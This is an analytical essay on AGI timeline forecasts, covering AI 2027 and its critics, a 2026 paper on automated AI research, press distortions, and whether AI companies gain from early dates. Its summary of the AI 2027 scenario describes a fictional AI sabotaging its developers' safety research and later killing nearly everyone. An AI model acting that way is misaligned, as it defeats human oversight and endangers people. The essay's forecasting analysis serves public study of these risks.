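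Other people who doubt the early dates want more regulation. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms. They listed worker exploitation, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results. These harms already have victims who can testify, and officials have limited time to hear them. People who worry about superintelligence tend to dispute that anyone has to choose between present harms and future risks, since disclosure rules would help with both.

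Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, over restrictions on who may build powerful AI. Their timeline is only part of the reason. They also think such restrictions would concentrate control in a few companies and make society more fragile, which would be a reason to oppose them even if AGI were due next year.

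### A petition without a year

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. The statement names no year, but says the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Its argument depends on that automation being fairly near, since someone who expected it in thirty years would see little hurry. But most of the argument is that nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole industry, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

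thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. He thinks this is why people with very different views could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

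News reports did not always preserve this distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote in Fortune that the employees wanted tools to slow it down "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder made clear that nobody had asked for a pause, but changed "could be close" to "on the verge".

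### How an extrapolation hardens

Two months later, 22 researchers published a paper that did contain a date, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research and development (R&D) projects by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

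GovAI, the research institute where Alan Chan works, published a summary under the same title, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Reporters in several countries then covered the paper, including the Greek site InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026) and the Korean journalist 정 (*AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, 2026).

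| Text | What AI would do | When | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, main text | R&D projects that take months | By mid-2028 | "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest that it will |
| Chan and colleagues, abstract | Most AI R&D, possibly all | Within a few years | "On track" |
| GovAI's summary | All AI R&D | Within the next few years | Some experts think that it could |
| InfoCom | All AI R&D | Within the next few years | Some experts estimate that it could |
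| 정 | Most complex projects that take months | Within two years | The researchers think that it could |

정 hardly changed the date, since two years from the article of 29 September 2026 is slightly later than mid-2028. 정 dropped the word "tentative" and presented some extrapolations as the judgement of all 22 researchers, but also wrote "could" where the paper has "will". The paper's abstract already omits the hesitation in its sentence about mid-2028. InfoCom's reporter gave no year and told readers that an intelligence explosion remained uncertain.

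Asked individually, some of the authors might have given a firmer date. In *Import AI 455* (2026), published four months before the paper, Clark put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, which is a bolder claim than the one about months-long projects. All 22 authors had to agree on the paper's text, so its wording probably reflects what the more doubtful among them would accept.

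Their policy requests hardly depend on their guess of mid-2028. They want AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and governments to consider placing auditors inside the companies, developing ways to pause particular automated research, and writing emergency plans. They argue that governments must prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. The companies' reports would help show whether mid-2028 was a good guess, so even people who doubt the date have some reason to want them.

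Chan and colleagues' estimate of how much AI progress could accelerate depends on r, the returns to research effort. This is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also enlarges the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling then comes faster than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and below 1 it slows. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

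Chan and colleagues name several possible obstacles. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion. Training a model can take three months or more, and some tasks may prove hard to automate. In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董 put the five weeks in the headline with a "may" but gave the conditions only further down the article.

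English-language headlines focused on a different sentence, in which the authors warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins. Olson (2026) kept the condition in the headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Stan (2026) left it out of *The window for action may close*, which readers could take to mean that the window is already closing.

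## Is AI 2027 a forecast or a piece of advocacy?

On the front page of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. Some readers still took it for a campaign document, and at least one praised it for that. Kokotajlo and colleagues have also had to explain several times what they meant by the year in the title.

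### Why the story takes place in 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, came out on 3 April 2025. They had good credentials as forecasters. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and in August 2021 Kokotajlo had written a scenario that anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Some of them also had a background in policy. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which used *AI 2027* to promote audits on the day it appeared, though that doesn't show that he was involved.

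Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

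AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that has nearly automated coding by early 2027. China steals its model. OpenBrain's AI then improves itself so fast that it becomes superintelligent within about a year. People inside the company notice signs that it is sabotaging their safety research, somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company people votes on whether to continue. In one ending, the committee votes to continue because China is only a few months behind, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. The resulting AI does what its makers want, though a few people may hold an alarming amount of power.

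The authors did not expect events to happen exactly as AI 2027 describes, and they did not pick the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. Always choosing the more likely option would leave it out, yet it has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. The team never worked out precisely what to aim for instead. They gave the AI specific goals that they thought had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. Even if a misaligned AI took over, Lifland puts the chance that it would kill everyone, as it does in the scenario, at less than 50%, although many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote it.

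Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2027 when the team began writing AI 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland says the team kept the story in 2027 because moving everything by a year or two would have been a lot of work, and because they all still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

AI 2027 was published alongside statistical models of the timeline, but the year in the story mostly didn't come from them. The team worked on the models late in the project, and Lifland says they mainly explained the team's reasoning. Still, the models led him to bring his median date for AGI forward to 2031, and they were part of the reason Kokotajlo pushed his back to 2028.

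### The green button and the red button

A writer on an internet forum argued that the main text of AI 2027 is advocacy because of its effect on readers. At the fork in the story, they see a green button for the good ending and a red one for the bad ending. In the good ending, the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight, with enough detail for a particular official, such as the vice-president, to imagine doing it himself. The writer thought this made the document a pitch to those officials, whether or not the authors intended one. The supporting research is on separate pages for readers who still want it after the story. The writer considered all this good practice and wished more AI researchers would do the same.

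The argument is convincing about the effect on readers but weaker as evidence that *AI 2027* isn't a forecast. Someone who thinks the future depends on a vote has to describe what happens after each result. An engineer who modelled a flood with and without a new barrier would also produce a good ending and a bad one, and most people who saw both would want the barrier.

Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing two endings. The authors wanted to work out what success would require, and they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also thought two endings would appeal to more people, the only one of these reasons that has much to do with persuasion. After writing the race ending, they spent a while trying to write a version in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the politics believable. In the published slowdown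 ending, humanity survives partly by luck, whereas someone advocating a slowdown would presumably have made it look more attractive.

AI 2027 was meant to change people's minds. Lifland said that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and he was pleased that many readers had concluded that AGI could come quickly. But advocacy aims at a particular decision, and persuading people that something may happen soon is an ordinary part of forecasting, as when a forecaster warns of a hurricane. Judged by its authors' stated purpose, AI 2027 therefore comes close to advocacy but falls short of it, though the forum writer is right that officials could easily read it as advice.

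Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) introduced his conversation with Kokotajlo by asking when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and was seriously worried by it, according to *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, an article on the Croatian site tportal that draws on the Washington Post. Being worried by the scenario does not require accepting the year 2027 or wanting the green ending.

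In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his complaint that such material is practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is imminent. He thinks it also distracts from flaws in the companies' own stories and strengthens the firms racing hardest. He is probably right that an early date helps a company raise money. But a company is unlikely to market its product with a story in which the product kills its customers, and the lead author of *AI 2027* had left OpenAI. An investor could still believe the date and ignore the ending, which would benefit the companies, but that isn't evidence of why the five authors wrote it. Marcus called the scenario conceivable, with "some very small probability" of happening as described, so he and the authors disagree partly about how likely it is.

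### The curve, the code and the graph

The most detailed criticism of that number came from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. He was willing to ignore *AI 2027*, but it kept spreading, so he read the code for its timeline models.

One model starts from METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given reliability. Lifland and his co-modeller Nikola Jurkovic extended this upwards until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that works 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human one. They gave a little over 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so *n* doublings take

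4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

The answer never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the time horizon on this curve becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 2026 was still the most likely year for a superhuman coder in the simulations, although the median moved to 2035.

The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of large disagreements on the forecast. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it needed ten years, 80 times as long. If every doubling took 4.5 months, Lifland's requirement would put the forecast more than two years later than Jurkovic's. On the superexponential curve, the difference is less than eight months, even before accounting for AI speeding up research.

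titotal saw little reason to choose this curve over many others. He drew a different accelerating curve with the same number of adjustable parameters, and it fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. In 2030 the time horizon is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that their choice of function was indeed "fairly arbitrary", but that titotal's alternative seemed less plausible to them. They accepted that without any built-in acceleration a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still above 10% on their other assumptions.

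Lifland expects some acceleration. He told AXRP that moving from a 100-year task to a 500-year task probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five, because anyone who can manage a century's work already knows how to plan and correct mistakes. An AI that beat the best humans at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the curve bends in 2026 or 2046, and Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations. In the group's later model he nevertheless raised the probability of superexponential growth to about 90%, this time with a wide range for its strength.

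The authors dropped another of their arguments for acceleration. They had written that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this supported a steeper curve. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay makes recent progress look faster than it was, so if anything it supports a gentler curve.

He also ran the model backwards and found that its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3–30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that they hadn't had time to examine this part closely, that it mostly concerned a version they had since replaced, and that the overall speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. This does little to answer the criticism, which questioned whether their intuition could be trusted.

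AI 2027 favoured a second model, called "benchmarks and gaps". Its write-up included a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The curve suggested that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulations never used this curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead entered their own ranges by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised for the word because a table in the write-up did list the ranges. The authors agreed that they should have explained it better, but defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve. They also said that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the model.

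Their worst mistake was a graph that showed METR's data with a curve climbing through it to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online as the scenario's prediction, but no version of the model had produced the curve. The caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, when the model used 10%, and the original graph left out the two oldest data points, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse. When titotal asked, Lifland plotted simulations that did reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published curve didn't represent them. He and Kokotajlo apologised. The error matters because Kokotajlo had plotted a newly released AI system on the graph and called it consistent with the forecast, when it was consistent only with the published curve.

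The group paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median, then edited this to say it plausibly would. That July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting, and he and Kokotajlo challenged others to do better. titotal had declined to propose his own model and advised people to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

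The evidence that the contents were slanted is mixed. Several of the errors favoured early dates, and correcting them moved Lifland's date back. But the group also put an outside forecast with a median of 2032 at the top of its timeline paper, which it would probably not have done if it wanted to hide later dates. Its clearest mistake was overstating how much the numbers could support. They combined measurements with the group's own judgement, but the charts made the result look more like measurement than it was. Lifland, one of the modellers, admitted in a discussion of the critique that the timeline paper had no prominent warning about this. He hesitated to add one because ordinary readers might then dismiss a forecast that he considered informative, and he allowed that this might be motivated reasoning. His admission is the best evidence that a wish to persuade affected the presentation.

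### Later, then earlier

The authors have revised their dates repeatedly since April 2025. The table gives medians from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts and from its later updates. In the table, "AGI" means TED-AI. The Automated Coder milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder milestone used in 2025.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, Automated Coder | Lifland, AGI |
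|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | – | January 2030 | – |

Newspapers covered the new model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The group complained that several papers had presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, when it used the settings of Lifland, who expects everything to happen later than Kokotajlo does. The group wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and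 it denied making a mistake.

The Independent's "three years" was more accurate than the complaint suggests. Since April, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. The shift from 2027 to 2034 was misleading because it reflected a change of forecaster and statistic as well as revised views. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was barely true, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, and he still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". His anger was partly understandable, because the title AI 2027 gives a year without a probability.

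In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought both men's Automated Coder medians forward again by roughly a year and a half, mostly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Some of Kokotajlo's change was a matter of judgement, because he had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to do three-year tasks reliably and cut this to one year after being impressed by Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

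By August the group wanted a method that depended less on the disputed curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) started from "uplift", how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 2 means AI doubles their speed, a gain of 1 over no AI. Kokotajlo guessed that the gain was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

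The starting figure of 2 was a compromise. METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 would make the predicted date about a year later. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo settled on November 2027, Brendan Halstead on January 2029 and Lifland on January 2030, all assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

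The update of 10 November 2026 changed the milestone as well as the date. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI progress had been 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of reaching that speed by November had been less than 4%. In the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

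A model that had just failed badly now produced one of the earliest dates. The authors were fairly open about this. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, warned that there might be modelling errors, and listed possible reasons why the model had been wrong. But most of the change rests on METR's estimate for one company, which has a wide margin of error, so someone who doubts that estimate has good reason to wait before adopting the new date.

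None of these revisions suggests that AI 2027 chose its date for political reasons. Kokotajlo's median estimate reached 2027 in December 2022, when he worked at OpenAI and more than a year before anyone began writing the scenario. He moved it later just before publication, although a campaigner would have wanted it to match the title, and kept moving it later even though the delays pleased critics. The AI Futures Project compiled this history itself and had to guess at some of the older figures, but most of the entries refer to statements made at the time. A hidden estimate that contradicted the public ones would weaken this conclusion, but nobody seems to have produced one.

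The people around the authors may still have influenced them. In the first half of 2024, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Colleagues can pass on good evidence, but they can also make an early date feel normal, so even an honest forecaster may end up with a slanted forecast.

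### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is open advocacy. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if it cheats. At the launch, the AI Futures Project called the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the prescription as slowing everything down.

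The year 2040 is therefore when superintelligence arrives if governments do as the authors ask, not a revised forecast. The authors write that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The recommendation includes a forecast, and the website accordingly describes the whole work as both. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says he would like to see many competing scenarios, some predictive and others prescriptive, so that readers can compare plans in the same detail.

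Lifland agreed with Daniel Filan, AXRP's interviewer, that the good ending of *AI 2027* mostly predicts what governments would do and expresses the hope that the technical work of making AI safe would succeed. *AI 2040* instead tries to predict the technical work and expresses the hope that governments will behave well. Reed objects to this hope about governments in Semafor's *View*, comparing it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

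*AI 2040* is also useful evidence about whether the green ending of *AI 2027* was a disguised policy proposal. If it was, the authors might have been expected to repeat it when they proposed a policy openly, but they proposed something quite different. In the green ending, the White House centralises computing power and gains a few months, while the plan in *AI 2040* spreads the technology among dozens of companies and takes a decade. The authors may still have written *AI 2027* to alarm people in general, but probably not to promote its particular remedy.

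Kokotajlo told Semafor that even with *Plan A* the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that the group would probably annoy many people with its clumsy framing. That is hard to square with tportal's report that he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes people will already be discussing ideas such as *Plan A* by then. If he wants a president to have a plan ready, he is trying to influence policy, however careful his analysis.

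By November, Lifland and colleagues had put the forecast and the policy in one post. They asked for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and linked to *AI 2040*. They argued that no company was on track to make a SAR safe and, like Christiano, they worried about Chinese theft. They had already recommended slowing down in July, when their dates were later, so their policy didn't depend on the 2027 date. The new date made the policy more urgent, and people who already wanted a slowdown had a reason to accept the date too readily.

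"Political" is a correct description of how people use the dates. An advocacy group used *AI 2027* on the day it came out, Marcus thinks AI companies benefit from it, and since 2026 its authors have used their own forecasts to call for a slowdown. They do this openly, and readers of the November post can judge its probabilities separately from the proposed pause. The post's headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", makes this harder because it doesn't mention that a deliberate slowdown might prevent the explosion. In January the authors had complained that newspapers made them sound confident about 2027, but their own headline would give the same impression to anyone who read only that.

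## Do AI companies gain from the dates they give?

Marcus's complaint that early dates amount to marketing applies more strongly to the people who run AI companies. They give dates too, and their firms stand to make money from the machines they predict.

### What the leaders have said

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The phrase is less precise than it sounds, since two thousand days from then falls in March 2030 and five thousand in 2038. A month later, Dario Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites both statements as examples of how uncertain the industry's dates are.

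Anthropic was less cautious in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy. In its submission, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. It asked for tighter export controls on AI chips, government testing of models for national-security risks, better security at the laboratories and far more electricity. In October 2026 powerful AI was still on the horizon in Anthropic's share prospectus, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

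| Speaker | Occasion | What the date is for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Essay, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Perhaps "a few thousand days" |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Essay, October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much later |
| Anthropic | Submission to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Press remarks, March 2025 | AI that matches humans at any task | In five to ten years |
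| OpenAI | Announcement, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | Interview, December 2025 | Deciding whether to let AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Post, November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving", with no date |

Anthropic's submission comes closest to a forecast that outsiders can check, although it gives no probability. When Altman announced OpenAI's target, he said the company might totally fail to meet it. Rzeczpospolita's *„Ostateczne ryzyko” rozwoju AI. Współzałożyciel Anthropic wskazuje ważną datę* (2025) reports that Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a date for a choice that people will face. In a post of 22 November, Wang mentioned "the next year" only as the period in which people's actions will matter greatly. On the same day, Elon Musk wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived",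 according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

### How an early date could pay

Investors pay less for a profit that is further away. For example, an investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about $580 billion today for a hypothetical company that is certain to build AGI in three years and be worth $1 trillion that day. If AGI were ten years away, the investor would pay about $160 billion. A chief executive who persuades the investor to believe the earlier date more than triples the company's value, even if the company has made no technical progress.

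AI companies have raised billions of dollars, but nobody seems to have measured how much an early date adds to the price of their shares. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, explicitly to fund AGI research, according to Belsunces Gonçalves. Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence within a few years, and Astera's *Генеральный директор Anthropic ожидает резкого роста ИИ до 2026 года* reports that Anthropic was about to seek $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion. But Anthropic's revenue also grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An investor with no opinion about AGI might have bought shares because of that growth.

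A stock-market listing increases what a company could gain or lose from the dates it gives. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. Investors expected the company to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. However, a bold date in a prospectus is risky, because the American law that protects many corporate forecasts from investors' lawsuits doesn't cover initial public offerings.

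Readers disagree about whether Anthropic used the prospectus to frighten people. Nearly a third of it covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic was selling investors the early arrival of self-improving AI but not the fear of it, which counts against the theory that AI companies use fear as a sales pitch, at least when they sell shares.

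Early dates may also help with recruiting. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", in a memo announcing a new laboratory and listing people hired from rivals. He was writing to employees, so he probably meant to attract or keep researchers. But Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* mentions reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million, which suggests that the prospect of superintelligence was not enough by itself, as rival laboratories could offer it too. A month later Zuckerberg published a letter saying that superintelligence was "now in sight". The letter also promoted Meta's smart glasses, as Jackson (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*.

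An early date strengthens the case for export controls because a chip ban only delays a rival. If Chinese companies need five years to make equivalent chips, a ban could decide a race that ends in 2027 but would matter much less in one that ends in 2045. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, and Amodei has campaigned for the controls. It is harder to show that the companies' dates led to the controls, because the United States imposed its first broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before Anthropic's submission.

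Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors if both have to pay for the same tests. Anthropic could easily afford a $5 million safety test, but the same test could ruin a start-up with $10 million in the bank. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, mostly spares start-ups because it places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A national system that tested every new model before release might not spare them.

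### Fear, urgency and deep hype

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI czar, thinks Anthropic's warnings are meant to protect it from competitors. An admiring Freedom Bunker article, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), collects his remarks. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he said that Amodei kept "making the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", and that people should worry about the agenda behind this. He agreed that uncontrollable superintelligence and widespread job losses were legitimate concerns, but said there was no evidence for so much alarm. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend regulation to serve itself.

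By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a specific proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. He said that Amodei and Hassabis were behind it, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted long delays that would let China win. The risk of delay is a serious objection to the proposal, but it has no bearing on whether Amodei believes his own dates. Sacks's evidence about motive is mainly a pattern of alarming announcements, which a sincerely alarmed company would also produce. He also overstated one of the predictions in the May podcast, when he spoke of "something like" half of white-collar jobs disappearing. Amodei had been talking about entry-level ones.

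In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with human lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* makes the case for this. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his announcement, and people from three advocacy groups, including Kokotajlo, shared the post within 15 minutes. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, has recommended grants of more than $2 million to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The timing shows that somebody briefed the newspaper in advance, but this is normal when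 people want publicity and doesn't make Coxon's warning insincere.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, agrees with Sacks that talk of AGI serves the companies, but it expects the result to be too little regulation. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. Schmidt's argument depends heavily on the date. Burning more gas to reach AGI might conceivably be worthwhile if it is three years away, but if it is forty years away, the extra emissions do decades of damage before any help comes.

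AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore what existing systems do to people, and that warnings of extinction make flawed products look all-powerful. But it overstates how close the companies say AGI is. It claims they "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but supports this with an essay in which Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI and a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Neither gave a date that close. It also cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. That was good evidence against the companies' confidence, but a researcher who doubted those methods could still have expected somebody to find a better one soon.

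Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. Nobody can check that promise, so the excitement lasts much longer. In this account, companies describe AGI as imminent when they want investment and freedom from regulation, and as decades away when somebody asks for results. Belsunces Gonçalves says that the changing dates "often reflect funding cycles", competition and the need to stay ahead.

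Testing this would require comparing each leader's dates with when their company was raising money. Belsunces Gonçalves instead lists dates from several people, who may disagree with each other. One of them, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, is evidence against the theory, because he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 back in 2011, long before the present boom. Amodei's "as early as 2026, or much later" sounds like deep hype, but an honest forecaster with a wide distribution would say the same thing. The date Anthropic gave in March 2025 fits the theory badly, since anyone can check it by the spring of 2027.

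The theory is also hard to refute, because Belsunces Gonçalves treats both opposing regulation and proposing safety rules as ways for technology leaders to keep their power. That may be true, but it means nothing a company says about regulation could count against the theory.

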